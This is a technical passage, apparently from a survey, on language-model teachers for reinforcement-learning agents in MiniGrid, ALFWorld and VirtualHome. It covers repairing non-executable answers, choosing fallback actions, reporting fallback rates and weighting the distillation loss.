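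The trained model was also easy to mislead. When the task description gave a false location for the target, the model went there first in every unseen game, and its success rate fell to 64.9 per cent. If a teacher relies this heavily on its prompt, a parser's mistake would lead directly to bad advice.

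## Detecting and repairing answers that cannot be executed

Before the teacher's answer can become advice, software has to check that it can parse the answer, that the answer names an available action, and that the action's preconditions hold in the current state. Suppose the agent holds nothing and sees a red key, a blue key and a blue door. Its available actions are explore, go to, pick up, drop and open. Each answer below fails a different check.

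| Answer | Test it fails | What the test needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| "One of the keys should fit." | Parsing | The required answer format |
| "Break down the blue door." | Availability | The options and the objects they apply to |
| "Open the blue door." | Preconditions | The current state and the rules for opening doors |

In symbols, let $g(y)$ be the action that the parser extracts from the reply $y$, and let $M(s)$ be the set of options, filled in with the objects known in state $s$. The executable options are then

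$$A(s) = \{k \in M(s) : \text{the preconditions of } k \text{ hold in } s\},$$

and an answer is executable if $g(y)$ exists and belongs to $A(s)$. The answer format is the same in every state, so the parsing test is cheap. The list of options changes as objects come into view. Checking preconditions takes a model of the environment, which a simulator has and a physical robot must estimate.

The tests are worth separating because the errors behave differently. *RLiD* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to write ALFWorld commands as text, and recorded how often the model's outputs failed.

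| Training iteration | Malformed outputs | Inadmissible commands | Successful episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.7% | 91.2% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 0.6% | 72.4% | 1.6% |
| 30 | 0.0% | 38.8% | 28.9% |
| 150 | 0.0% | 7.4% | 91.4% |

The model learned the format within four iterations, but still wrote some inadmissible commands after 150 iterations. In separate test episodes after 30 iterations, 54 per cent of the inadmissible commands were correctly worded repeats of a command that had worked earlier but was no longer admissible because the state had changed. Another 29 per cent were empty. LLM4Teach and SAGE do not update the teacher during training, so its errors will not decrease in this way, and the designer has to repair or prevent them.

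### Matching the answer to a permitted action

If only the wording is wrong, software can replace the answer with the most similar permitted action. Huang and colleagues did this in VirtualHome, a simulated household with 42 basic actions. They listed all 47,522 permitted combinations of actions and objects, and used a small language model to turn each one into a vector that represents its meaning. The same model converted each phrase $\hat a$ that the planning model wrote. The software then chose the permitted action $a$ with the highest score,

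$$\frac{f(\hat a)\cdot f(a)}{\|f(\hat a)\|\,\|f(a)\|} + \beta\, P(\hat a),$$

where $f$ gives the vector, $P(\hat a)$ is the average log probability of the phrase's tokens under the planning model, and $\beta$ is a weight. The first term measures how closely the two meanings match. The chosen action replaced the original phrase in the prompt, so the model planned its next step from what the agent would actually do.

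This repair can turn "open TV" into "switch on TV", and in MiniGrid it would probably turn "grab the blue key" into "pick up the blue key". The table gives the results for two models. Ten people judged whether each plan would accomplish its task.

| Planning model | Executable, before and after | Correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, 12 billion parameters | 18% → 79% | 65% → 55% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 8% → 73% | 78% → 66% |

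Huang and colleagues achieved these gains by combining matching with two other changes. They chose a worked example similar to the task and corrected the plan after every step. With those two changes alone, only 31 per cent of Codex's plans and 36 per cent of GPT-3's were executable, so matching was the most important of the three.

They found two main reasons for the fall in correctness. Some phrases, such as "brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste", combine several actions, and no single permitted action matches them well. The software also stops a plan when no permitted action scores above a threshold. Other plans therefore ended too early, partly because VirtualHome lacks some of the actions those plans needed.

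Matching also does not check preconditions. The list contains every action that the simulator accepts in at least one state, so an answer can match "take milk out of the fridge" while the fridge is closed. Restricting the list to $A(s)$ would make every match executable, but the substitute might serve a different purpose. If the agent has no key and the answer is "open the blue door", the executable action with the closest wording is probably "go to the blue door", but the useful one is "pick up the blue key". The student would receive the substitute as if the teacher had recommended it. Logging the original answer and its similarity score would at least let a person find such cases.

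### Asking again

Software can also return a rejected answer to the model and ask for another. In *Extracting Heuristics from Large Language Models for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bhambri, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2024) used this method to produce plans, which they converted into extra rewards for a student.

In one key-and-door example, the agent faces a wall and the key is in the cell to its right. The language model outputs "pickup key". A program that models the environment rejects this action because the agent isn't facing the key. The next prompt includes that reason, the two feasible actions (turn right and turn left), and a note that the model has already tried "pickup key". The model then outputs "turn right", which is correct, but a random choice between the two remaining actions would have been correct half the time.

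Bhambri and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku and Llama 3 8B in three small rooms. When the models wrote a whole plan at once without checks, only two of the twelve combinations of model and room produced a plan that reached the goal. With step-by-step checking, their table of results shows eight. In the room with a key and a door, however, only GPT-3.5 succeeded. The models tended to repeat useless actions until they ran out of steps, and actions such as turning left and right never triggered a correction because they were valid. Bhambri and colleagues allowed 30 steps and ten repeats per step, so a single plan could take up to 330 calls.

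Checking sometimes coincided with worse results. Averaged over three runs, Claude Haiku reached all five subgoals in a larger key-and-door task when it wrote the whole plan at once, but only 47 per cent of them when it planned step by step with a checker. Bhambri and colleagues suspect that writing a complete plan is easier for some models than planning step by step, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the checks.

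A simple calculation shows what repeats should cost. If every answer fails independently with probability $q$, and the software allows $R$ repeats, then

$$\text{expected calls} = \frac{1-q^{R+1}}{1-q}, \qquad \Pr(\text{no executable answer}) = q^{R+1}.$$

With $q = 0.3$ and five repeats, this gives an average of 1.43 calls per decision and a 0.07 per cent chance of ending without an executable answer. But real failures are not independent, especially at temperature zero, so each new prompt has to add information, such as the reason the previous answer was rejected.

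The reason an answer is invalid also matters for soft advice. Suppose the teacher is sampled ten times while the agent holds no key. Four answers are "open the blue door", three are "pick up the blue key", and three recommend the other key. If the software discards the four invalid answers, the advice is split evenly between the two keys. If it instead asks again and explains that the agent needs a key first, the teacher may well change those four answers to "pick up the blue key", giving that action a probability of 0.7.

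Feedback about format is easier to provide because it doesn't require a full model of the environment. In Dagan and colleagues' Minecraft tasks, the model receives an error message if it tries to move an item to its current slot or gives a quantity outside the limits.

Some mistakes pass all three tests because the parser reads only part of the answer. If a menu lists "1 go to the red key" and "2 go to the blue key", the model might reply "1 go to the blue key". Software that reads only the number would send the agent to the red key. *Large Language Models as Common-Sense Heuristics* (Borro, Riddle and colleagues, 2025) requires both the number and the name, and treats a mismatch as an error. SAGE reads only the number, so it would miss the mismatch.

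Their system uses GPT-4o-mini to choose every action in VirtualHome, in homes with about 450 objects. The software splits the list of applicable actions into parts of up to 100, and the model picks one candidate from each part, then chooses among the candidates. If the number and name in a first-round reply refer to different actions, the software keeps both as candidates. If this happens in the final choice, the software repeats the query, quotes the previous reply and explains that it was not among the options. A run fails if it needs more than ten of these repeats in total. The paper's example has five parts, so each action takes six calls, and a plan of the maximum 20 actions would take about 120.

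Every plan was executable because the list contained only applicable actions, but the system completed only 41 per cent of runs across ten household tasks. The completion rate rose to 69 per cent when the prompt included a rough plan that the same model had written beforehand.

In one task, the agent had to throw away an apple. The model usually had it pick up the apple, open the bin and choose "drop" instead of "put in". Dropping the apple releases it without putting it in the bin. The success rate was 2 per cent, with or without a rough plan. After Borro and colleagues removed "drop" from the environment, the success rate rose to 68 per cent without a plan and 100 per cent with one. Asking the model again could not have corrected the mistake, because "drop" was executable.

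### Repairs inside an option

An option's code can include the missing step. For example, Zhou and colleagues' "pick up" option first drops whatever the agent is holding. This takes a few extra movements but no further calls to the language model.

All five MiniGrid options can start in any state, so formally $A(s)$ equals $M(s)$ and the precondition test never rejects anything. Advice that would otherwise be non-executable can then be carried out, though only some of it is useful and some is bad.

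If the agent holds the red key and the teacher recommends picking up the blue one, which opens the door, the repair is correct. But if the agent already holds the blue key and the teacher recommends the red one, the option will put down the key the agent needs. A stricter option would fail instead, so the agent would keep the blue key and the designer would see that something was wrong. The student in LLM4Teach might not follow the teacher's advice, but the update would still make it more likely to swap the keys.

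The "open" option has no such repair and only tries to interact with whatever is in front of the agent. If the teacher recommends opening a door on the other side of the room, the formula for the teacher's policy turns this into an interaction with an empty cell, so the student is trained towards an action that does nothing.

A designer could rewrite "open" so that it finds the matching key, walks to the door and unlocks it. The teacher's answer would then nearly always work, but the option would contain the solution to the task, leaving the student little to learn from the teacher.

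### Weighting answers by feasibility

Scoring a fixed list of actions, as GLAM does with token probabilities, prevents answers that are malformed or not on the list, but the chosen action may still be impossible at that moment. Ahn and colleagues addressed this in their kitchen robot by multiplying each skill's language-model probability by its estimated chance of success. The estimate came from a network trained by reinforcement learning on whether attempts at each skill succeeded.

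In the example with two keys, suppose the language model gives 0.6 to opening the blue door and 0.2 to picking up each key. If the chance of success is 0.05 for the door and 0.9 for either key, the products are 0.03, 0.18 and 0.18. A teacher could rescale them to about 0.08, 0.46 and 0.46 and use them as soft advice. The impossible action now has little weight, but the red and blue keys are still equally likely because the agent can pick up either.

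Ahn and colleagues compared three ways of choosing skills on 101 instructions. People judged whether the chosen sequence of skills would carry out each instruction. Eleven instructions tested whether the system took the current state into account, for example by starting with part of the job already done.

| Method | All 101 instructions | 11 state-dependent instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Highest language-model score | 67% | 18% |
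| Free text matched to the nearest skill | 74% | 36% |
| Score weighted by feasibility | 84% | 64% |

The state-dependent results correspond to two, four and seven successes out of eleven, so they are imprecise, but they differ in the expected direction. Choosing the highest-scoring permitted skill did no better than matching free text. Most of the benefit came from knowing what the robot could do at that moment.

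The feasibility estimates also caused 35 per cent of the full system's planning errors, including most of its failures on the state-dependent instructions. If the estimate for the right skill is wrongly close to zero, the system is unlikely to choose that skill, even if the language model rates it highly. The language model caused the other 65 per cent. On the longest tasks, it often stopped too early, for instance after the robot had fetched one of two objects.

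These estimates take a lot of work to obtain for a physical robot. Three people watched a video of each attempt, and it counted as a success only if at least two of them agreed that it had succeeded. The researchers also trained the estimates partly in simulation. In MiniGrid, the program can look up whether the agent has a key and where it stands, so a simple check would replace the learned estimate.

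### Constrained decoding and menus

Constrained decoding prevents invalid text while the model is writing. At every token, the software blocks all continuations that would lead outside the permitted answers and rescales the probabilities of the rest. The finished answer always parses and names a permitted action.

Constraining the output to permitted answers can also distort the answer. Suppose the agent has the blue key and stands at the blue door, and the permitted answers include "open the blue door" and "explore". The model gives a probability of 0.90 to starting with "unlock", 0.06 to "explore" and 0.04 to "open". The software blocks "unlock", and after rescaling, "explore" has a probability of 0.6. The model's original answer was right in substance, but the constraint makes a worse action the most likely one. Matching by meaning would probably have handled this case better. Single-letter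 labels avoid the wording problem because the model doesn't have to reproduce the action's name.

Chen and colleagues use such labels in RLiD. Ordinary code lists the available actions and labels them A, B, C and so on, and the model reads the whole menu in one pass. If $z_j$ is its score for label $j$, the probability of choosing that action is

$$\pi(j \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{z_i}},$$

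where $x$ is the prompt and $k$ the number of actions on the menu. Only the menu's labels enter the sum, so an invalid output is impossible. In Sokoban, this made 3.4 to 4.9 times as many decisions per second as a version that first wrote about 30 words of reasoning.

These menus eliminated invalid answers but not wrong ones. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with them by reinforcement learning on ALFWorld solved an average of 82.5 per cent of unseen games and failed the rest using only admissible actions. A smaller model solved 44.5 per cent of the Sokoban puzzles.

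The best ALFWorld results came from training a second model on the successful games of a menu-based model. The menu-based model played 3,297 training games, and the second model, the student, learned from 26,088 decisions in the successful ones to write the chosen commands as ordinary text. Its prompt included the admissible commands and a running record of what the agent had found and done. Across three training runs, the student solved all 134 unseen and all 140 familiar games, with no malformed or inadmissible output. Another version, which never saw the list of admissible commands, solved 99.3 per cent of the unseen games. Without the running record, the average fell to 89.3 per cent. These students are themselves language models trained on thousands of successful decisions, so their results do not carry over to an untrained teacher with the same menu.

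Models also tend to choose certain labels more often, regardless of what the labels stand for. In Sokoban, a model trained without a correction for this bias chose one label almost regardless of the puzzle and solved only 5.9 per cent of puzzles. Chen and colleagues shuffled the menus during training and either penalised uneven use of the labels or adjusted the labels' scores. When they collected decisions from the trained ALFWorld model, they averaged its probabilities over two menu orders. A designer could also average a fixed teacher's probabilities this way, but it would require a second pass through the model.

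Choosing a label immediately leaves no room for written reasoning. Chen and colleagues tested a hybrid that writes up to 64 tokens of reasoning before picking a label from the menu. In Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, the hybrid solved 44.2 per cent of problems and the direct choice solved 44.4 per cent. Training the hybrid took about twice as long. In a sample of 256 problems, every move was legal, but only 42 per cent of each version's moves left a problem that could still be solved.

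On multiple-choice science questions, a stronger small model scored 85.8 per cent with written reasoning and 84.0 per cent without it. A large chat model might lose more if it had to answer immediately, so letting a teacher reason first and then restricting its choice of answers seems the safer design.

A menu may also not show why an action is missing. In Borro and colleagues' tooth-brushing task, the model usually had the agent pick up both the toothbrush and the toothpaste, which left no hand free to open the tube. "Open toothpaste" was then missing from the menu, with no explanation, and the success rate was 10 to 12 per cent. A hint that opening the tube requires a free hand raised it to between 28 and 66 per cent, depending on the rough plan in the prompt. Even with the hint, the model often failed to work out the right order. When the toothpaste was already open, the success rate was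 at least 90 per cent.

In other tasks, such as ALFWorld, the menu of admissible actions can reveal an object's location before the agent has observed it. A teacher with such a menu may give good advice based on information the student doesn't have. Building the menu only from objects the agent has already observed would reduce this problem.

Filtering out invalid answers after generation does not necessarily help either. Chen and colleagues sampled four commands at each step from another trained student, SmolLM2-1.7B. Taking the first admissible command solved 94.0 per cent of unseen games, compared with 96.3 per cent for the student's single most likely output. The difference is only three games, and random sampling may have lowered the quality of the proposals. When the menu-based model instead chose the best of the four, the student solved every game. The gain came from ranking the admissible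 commands, which none of the three tests does.

With most menus, the model also has to choose an action even when none of those listed is good. In Dagan and colleagues' Minecraft tasks, 17 per cent of which have no solution, the model can end the attempt by answering "impossible". A teacher's menu could similarly include "none of these", but the software would need a fallback action for when the teacher chooses it.

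## Choosing a fallback action and its effect on learning

Sometimes every repair fails and the software has no executable answer. If the language model controls the agent, the agent still has to act at the next step, so the designer needs to choose a fallback action. The choice matters more when the model is a teacher, because the fallback can end up in the student's training data.

### Fallback rules in published systems

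Several systems use a fixed default. *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) tests language models on six game environments, including the dungeon game NetHack. If a model gives an invalid action, the software reports the error to the model, takes a default action such as doing nothing or moving north, and logs the event. In *AutoEnv* (2025), which measures how agents learn across many environments, the agent code returns "MoveNorth" if the call to the model fails. An agent that only moves north will soon get stuck against a wall, so this default explores little, although a comment in the code describes it as simple exploration.

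Doing nothing is safer near lava, but it may leave the next prompt unchanged, and the model may then repeat its unusable answer until time runs out. BALROG's error message makes this repetition less likely.

In *Belief-State Engine*, a program tracks the probability of each hidden state, and the language model receives these probabilities instead of the history. The model must reply with one line in a fixed format. If it doesn't, the software samples a second answer at temperature zero. If that fails too, the software uses a default action, which depends on the task.

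One task is the Tiger problem, in which the agent has to open one of two doors. Opening the safe door earns 10 points, and opening the one with the tiger loses 100. Listening loses 1 point and indicates the tiger's side correctly 85 per cent of the time. The default is to listen, which makes sense because opening a door with no information loses 45 points on average. The other task is an attack on a simulated computer network, where the default is "no-op-scan". The task's action list includes scanning, with a penalty of 0.5, and waiting, with a penalty of 0.1, but not "no-op-scan", so the default's penalty is unclear.

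A random action is less likely to leave the agent stuck. Zhai, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Vision-Language Models as Decision-Making Agents via Reinforcement Learning*, use the rule

$$
f(y) = \begin{cases} a & \text{if the reply } y \text{ contains "action": "}a\text{"},\\ \text{a uniformly random legal action} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}
$$

*GTR* (2025) uses the same rule, but a legal action can still be a bad one, such as dropping the right key or stepping into lava.

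In both systems, the same model acts and learns, and the update uses the probability of the text it wrote. If a malformed reply precedes a lucky random action, the update makes that reply more likely. This effect should average out over many attempts, as long as valid replies earn more reward than random actions do.

Exploring is often a better default in MiniGrid, because it may reveal the missing key or door. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* (Kadkol and Wong, 2026) uses an advice program whose last branch makes the agent follow the walls. Exploring wastes steps, though, if the agent can already see everything it needs.

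If the model has written a plan with several steps, the agent can still follow the usable ones. Hu and colleagues' published code for When2Ask skips any step with an unknown verb and, in ColoredDoorKey, any step that names an object the agent has not seen. If no steps are left, the agent does nothing for one time step and the software queries the model again. If the answer has no plan in curly brackets, the software repeats the prompt with no limit on attempts.

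Skipping a step can make the rest of the plan useless. Suppose the plan is to go to the blue key, grab it, go to the locked blue door and toggle the door (MiniGrid's term for opening it). If the code recognises "pick up" but not "grab", it skips the second step, and the agent tries to open the door without the key.

The prompt's wording does not always match what the code can parse either. In ColoredDoorKey, the code needs a colour to identify an object, but the published prompt's examples include phrases such as "go to key". If a model copied this wording exactly, the agent would do nothing.

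These fallbacks also affect what When2Ask learns. At the code's default settings, the policy that decides when to query the model receives a penalty of 0.06 whenever a query returns the same plan as the previous one. If the model keeps returning the same unusable plan, the policy receives this penalty at every step, even if it never chose to query.

A default can also depend on the state. In *An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration* (2026), language models help restore electricity after a power cut. If the model's choice is missing or invalid, the software picks the candidate plan with the highest score. A plan scores higher for restoring more load and more critical sites, and lower for each breach of voltage or line limits. A MiniGrid designer could write a similar scoring rule, but a good enough rule would leave little need for a language model.

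In LLM4Teach, the student chooses its own actions and the software queries the teacher only afterwards, so a missing answer cannot delay an episode, but it does leave a gap in the training targets. Zhou and colleagues do not explain how they fill such gaps, either in their paper or in the instructions published with their code.

### How a fallback becomes a training target

If a language model is choosing the agent's actions and gives one unusable answer, doing nothing for a step does little harm. With a limit of 150 steps, MiniGrid's reward formula subtracts 0.006 for each extra step, and the next answer may be fine. But if a student imitates the fallback, the update makes it more likely to do nothing in that state and, because neural networks generalise, in similar states. The effect can persist after training unless the environment's rewards correct it.

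Failures that recur in the same kind of state do the most damage. Suppose the teacher's answer always fails when the agent stands at the blue door with the blue key, and the software substitutes "do nothing". The student might learn to do nothing there 99 per cent of the time and divide the rest evenly among the other six actions. It would try to open the door only about once in 600 steps, compared with about once in seven for a student that chose evenly among all seven actions. The fallback therefore makes it much harder for the student to find the reward that would correct the mistake.

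With soft advice, a fallback may replace only some of the answers. Let $u$ be the share of answers that are unusable, $p$ the advice from the usable ones, and $d$ the probabilities that the fallback gives to each movement. The student's target is then

$$\tilde\pi_T(a \mid s) = (1-u)\,p(a \mid s) + u\,d(a \mid s).$$

In the earlier example, six of the ten sampled answers were to go to the blue key, three were to explore and one was to go to the red key. Going to either key started with a step forward, and exploring started with a left turn. Now suppose that two of the six blue-key answers are unusable, so $u = 0.2$.

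| Treatment of the two unusable answers | Forward | Left | Other movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| None needed (all ten usable) | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Drop them | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 |
| Replace them with "explore" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Replace them with doing nothing | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Replace them with random movements | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.14 |

Dropping the two failed answers distorts the advice least here, but still distorts it because both failures came from the same option. If every option failed equally often, dropping the failures would leave the probabilities unchanged on average. In practice, some options probably fail more often because they have longer names or more preconditions.

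Replacing them with "explore" changes the teacher's top option, because exploring now has five votes and the blue key has four. When the routes to the keys split and the blue key is to the right, the target is 0.5 for turning left and 0.4 for turning right, so the student learns to turn away from the key that most of the original answers recommended.

### When to mask the distillation loss

If all ten answers are unusable, there is nothing left to rescale, and any replacement becomes the whole target. The alternative is to mask the distillation loss, which means leaving the state out of the imitation part of training. The student still learns from the reward there. If $D_i$ is the distillation loss in state $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 when the state has usable advice and 0 when it doesn't, the masked average is

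$$\frac{\sum_i m_i D_i}{\sum_i m_i}.$$

Dividing the imitation loss by the number of all states, rather than only the unmasked ones, would weaken the teacher's overall influence whenever its answers failed. If a fifth of the states were masked and losses in the rest were similar, imitation would count for about a fifth less.

Masking takes very little code. When2Ask's training code already multiplies its losses by a similar mask, which is set to zero to exclude the empty entries that make episodes of different lengths fit in one array.

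Filling the gap with the student's own probabilities has almost the same effect as masking. For the usual distillation losses, the size and direction of the update depend on the gap between the student's policy $\pi_\theta$ and the target. If the software holds the target fixed during the update, this gap is

$$\pi_\theta - \big[(1-u)\,p + u\,\pi_\theta\big] = (1-u)\,(\pi_\theta - p).$$

If two of ten answers are unusable, the student moves towards the remaining advice with 80 per cent of the usual strength. If all ten are unusable, the gap between the student and its target is zero, so the teacher has no effect. This is a reasonable way to handle partial failures, because the advice loses influence as more of it fails. But the target for an unusable answer has to be the student's full set of probabilities. Using only the student's most likely action would make it more certain of whatever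 it already preferred.

Masking makes most sense when the fallback, such as a random move or "do nothing", only keeps the episode going. If the fallback is behavior the designer wants to teach, such as exploring when no key or door is in view, the student can imitate it. But masking leaves the student without the teacher's help in the states where the teacher fails. If the task requires a step in one of those states that is hard to discover by chance, fixing the parser or the prompt will help more than any choice of fallback.

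Executing a fallback and imitating it are separate decisions. A random move that leads into lava is a bad move to imitate, but executing it produces a real outcome that the student can learn from. In SAGE, where the agent makes the move that the teacher suggests, a designer could execute the fallback without training the student to imitate it. In LLM4Teach, the designer only decides whether the student imitates the fallback.

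The reward-based part of training may also need an adjustment. PPO assumes that the student's own policy chose the recorded actions, so the software has to exclude fallback actions or account for how they were chosen.

### Advice written once as a program

Kadkol and Wong avoid missing answers by using the language model before training starts. They gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 a description of each MiniGrid task and the documentation for RLang, a language for giving task knowledge to reinforcement-learning agents. The model wrote a program that reads an observation and returns an action. They then ran the program and described any failures to the model so it could fix them. The simplest task needed no corrections and the longest needed about six. The finished program gives advice without further calls to the model.

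The program for Unlock, in which the agent must pick up a key and unlock a door, checks its rules in order. If the door ahead is open, the agent moves through it, and if it is closed or locked, the agent toggles it. Otherwise it picks up a key directly ahead, walks towards a visible key, or walks towards a visible door. If none of these rules applies, the agent turns right at a wall, moves forward into an empty cell, and turns left in all other cases, so every observation leads to an executable action.

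The default branch runs only when no earlier rule applies, so it cannot make up for a bad rule. In the condensed version that Kadkol and Wong print, the rule for a locked door does not check whether the agent has the key. An agent that reached the door before finding the key would keep toggling it without success, and the exploring branch would never run. Kadkol and Wong saw similar problems in UnlockPickup, a longer task in which the agent must also drop the key and fetch a box from the next room. Some programs made the agent circle or alternate between the same few actions.

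The student estimates the future reward of each action. It first trains on successful episodes played by the program. When it begins playing its own episodes, it chooses a random action a quarter of the time, follows the program a quarter of the time, and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated reward. Over the first fifth of training, the shares of random and program-chosen actions each fall to 2.5 per cent. Random moves can free the agent from a loop at the door.

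In the three tasks that involve objects, students without advice had returns near zero for most of training, while students with the program's advice learned much sooner. A separate test compared handwritten programs. In UnlockPickup, one program relied heavily on its default branch, reacting only to the cell ahead and otherwise following the walls. Its students' return levelled off near 0.1, while students with better programs started at 0.3 to 0.4 and kept improving. In the two easier tasks, all the programs led to similar returns within a million steps.

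Another experiment shows indirectly what a random fallback might do. Kadkol and Wong started with a correct program for UnlockPickup and replaced its actions at one stage with random ones. The resulting advice is similar to that of a teacher whose answers always fail at that stage, where software replaces them with random moves.

| Stage with random actions | Return of the program alone | Student's progress |
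|---|---|---|
| Picking up the key, or toggling the door | about 0.88 | about 0.9 within 500,000 steps |
| Going to the door | about 0.56 | similar, after a short delay |
| Going to the box | about 0.2 | similar return only near the end of training |

The harm from a random fallback depends heavily on where it occurs. An agent next to a key will soon pick it up by chance, but one that moves at random takes a long time to reach a box in another room. With random actions on the way to both the door and the box, students levelled off at about 0.6, while students without any advice stayed near zero.

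To train these students, Kadkol and Wong first trained a network to imitate the program, then ran the network and recorded how much reward followed each observation. They used these records to set the students' starting values, giving every action in a given state the same value. Each student therefore began with an estimate of which states were promising, but no preference for any action. It still followed the program on some exploratory moves.

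Students that instead trained directly on the flawed program's successful episodes started well, but their return fell to near zero between 500,000 and one million steps. With one flawed stage, it had recovered only to 0.4–0.7 after two million steps. This supports executing doubtful advice without imitating it, but the comparison is confounded because the method that avoided imitation also learned from failed episodes and from each episode's total reward.

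### Measuring and reporting fallbacks

A paper on a language-model teacher should report the fallback rate, which is the share of decisions for which no executable answer remained after all repairs. Reporting how often the first answer failed is also useful, because repeated queries can keep the fallback rate very low even when first answers often fail, but at considerable cost. For soft advice, the share of unusable samples also matters.

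*Belief-State Engine* treats the fallback rate as one of its main measures, partly to prevent retries from favouring one method unnoticed. Its main results tables omit the rate but include the number of model calls. In the Tiger problem, the agent with calculated probabilities made 2.45 calls per episode. It listened 1.45 times on average and then opened a door, so it probably never retried. In the network task, it made 32.7 calls in episodes of at most 30 decisions, which suggests at least 2.7 retries per episode. An agent that saw only the latest observation made 30.8 calls. The call counts don't show how many retries ended in the fallback action.

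The rate of unusable answers also depends on how they are defined. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), which trains a small language model on a larger one's decisions in ALFWorld, treats a reply as invalid if it lacks action tags or contains Chinese characters. A reply could therefore name the right action and still be counted as invalid.

A low average fallback rate can hide a serious problem. If an episode lasts 36 steps and the teacher fails only at the door, the rate is 2.8 per cent, but the student never receives advice on the action that completes the task. Papers should therefore report the rate for each type of state. In MiniGrid, a simple way to do this is to group states by their text description.

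The fallback rate can also change during training even though the teacher does not. Early on, the student mostly wanders around the room, but it reaches the door more often as it improves. If the teacher's answers tend to fail at the door, the fallback rate will rise. A single rate for the whole run would not show this increase.

Scores also need careful interpretation, because a sensible fallback action can make a useless model look competent. In the Tiger problem, with listening as the fallback, a model that never gave a valid answer would listen for all 20 steps and have a discounted return of −12.8. The GPT-4o agent that saw only the latest observation averaged −12.0, only slightly better, although it chose the right door in 80 per cent of episodes.

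Conversely, in Paglieri and colleagues' tests, Google's API flagged harmless prompts from a text game as unsafe, and the Gemini models scored zero on that game. The score reflects the blocked calls, not the models' ability to play.

The most informative comparison for a teacher would train one group of students with the fallback targets and another with those states masked. A third group could receive the default action as advice in every state, without a language model, to show how much of the improvement comes from the default. That share could be large in ALFWorld, where Chen and Chen's script solved every unseen game by searching in a fixed order. Zhou and colleagues report neither a fallback rule nor a fallback rate, so their results do not show whether fallback actions replaced any of the teacher's answers in the student's targets.

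## Training the student, and deciding when it asks

A training target changes the student's network only through a loss function. In LLM4Teach, the loss also includes the environment's reward, so the designer has to decide how much weight to give the target and the reward.

### One loss for advice and reward

Zhou and colleagues train the student by minimising

$$L(\theta) = L_{RL}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_\theta}\big[D\big(\pi_T(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)\big)\big],$$

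where $\theta$ stands for the student's parameters. $L_{RL}$ is the ordinary PPO loss, which makes rewarded actions more likely. $D$ is the distillation loss, which measures how far the student's policy $\pi_\theta$ is from the teacher's policy $\pi_T$, averaged over the states the student visits. The weight $\lambda$ sets the teacher's influence.

The usual choice for $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

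$$D(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \sum_a \pi_T(a \mid s)\,\ln\frac{\pi_T(a \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}.$$

Suppose the teacher gives 0.7 to moving forward, 0.3 to turning left and nothing to turning right, while the student gives them 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Then

$$D = 0.7 \ln\frac{0.7}{0.2} + 0.3 \ln\frac{0.3}{0.5} \approx 0.72 \text{ nats}$$

A nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. This state adds 7.2 to the loss when $\lambda$ is 10 and 0.07 when $\lambda$ is 0.1. Swapping the two policies would make the divergence infinite, because the student sometimes turns right and the teacher never recommends it.

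The student's network gives each action a score and converts the scores into probabilities. The distillation loss pushes each score by $\lambda$ times the teacher's probability minus the student's. With $\lambda = 1$, it pushes the score for forward up by 0.5, left down by 0.2 and right down by 0.3. If the scores moved by exactly these amounts, the student's probabilities would become 0.34 for forward, 0.43 for left and 0.23 for right.

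The reward can push against the distillation loss. Suppose the student turned left and got a return 0.5 higher than it usually gets from that state, a difference called the advantage. PPO then pushes the score for "left" up by $0.5 \times (1 - 0.5) = 0.25$, while the distillation loss pushes it down by $0.2\lambda$. The two balance at $\lambda = 1.25$, so the score falls when $\lambda$ is 10 (2 down against 0.25 up) and rises when $\lambda$ is 0.1 (0.02 down against 0.25 up).

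Each round of training in MiniGrid starts with the student playing ten episodes. The software then describes every recorded state to the teacher and stores the resulting probabilities. Finally, it goes through the data three times in batches of 128 steps, updating the student after each batch to reduce the combined loss. If episodes last about 36 steps, a round has roughly 360 states and nine updates.

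Since the student plays the episodes, the teacher comments on the states that the student's mistakes lead to. If the teacher made every move, it might never walk into the wrong corner, and so never show the student what to do there. *Proximal Policy Distillation* (2024) reports that letting the student play typically produces better students than letting the teacher play.

Schmitt and colleagues used cross-entropy instead of KL divergence. The two differ only by the teacher's entropy, which the student cannot change, so they produce the same updates. Schmitt and colleagues also stress that the student is not supposed to end up with the teacher's policy. They compare the imitation term to the small bonus that many algorithms give for random behaviour, which keeps an agent exploring but is not meant to make it fully random.

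In Habitat, where an action is a set of eleven numbers, Zhou and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one policy into the other. This suits continuous actions because it distinguishes small errors from large ones. If the teacher always sets a motor to 0.50, the Wasserstein distance is 0.01 for a student that always sets it to 0.51 and 0.40 for one that always sets it to 0.90, while the KL divergence is infinite for both.

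### Fading the teacher out

Zhou and colleagues lower $\lambda$ in stages:

$$\lambda_i = \begin{cases} \lambda_0 - k i & \text{for rounds before } i_1,\\ \lambda_c & \text{from } i_1 \text{ to } i_2,\\ 0 & \text{after } i_2.\end{cases}$$

Only one of the four schedules compared on ColoredDoorKey worked. The middle columns of the table use the balance point from the example above. That point depends on the state, so it is only a rough guide.

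| Schedule for $\lambda$ | Rounds above 1.25 | Rounds below 1.25, before zero | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 for 2,000 rounds, then 0 | 0 | 2,000 | Failed |
| 10 to 0 over 1,000 rounds | 875 | 125 | Failed |
| 10 to 0 over 2,000 rounds | 1,750 | 250 | Failed |
| 10 to 0.1 over 1,000 rounds, 0.1 for 1,000 more, then 0 | 884 | 1,116 | Succeeded |

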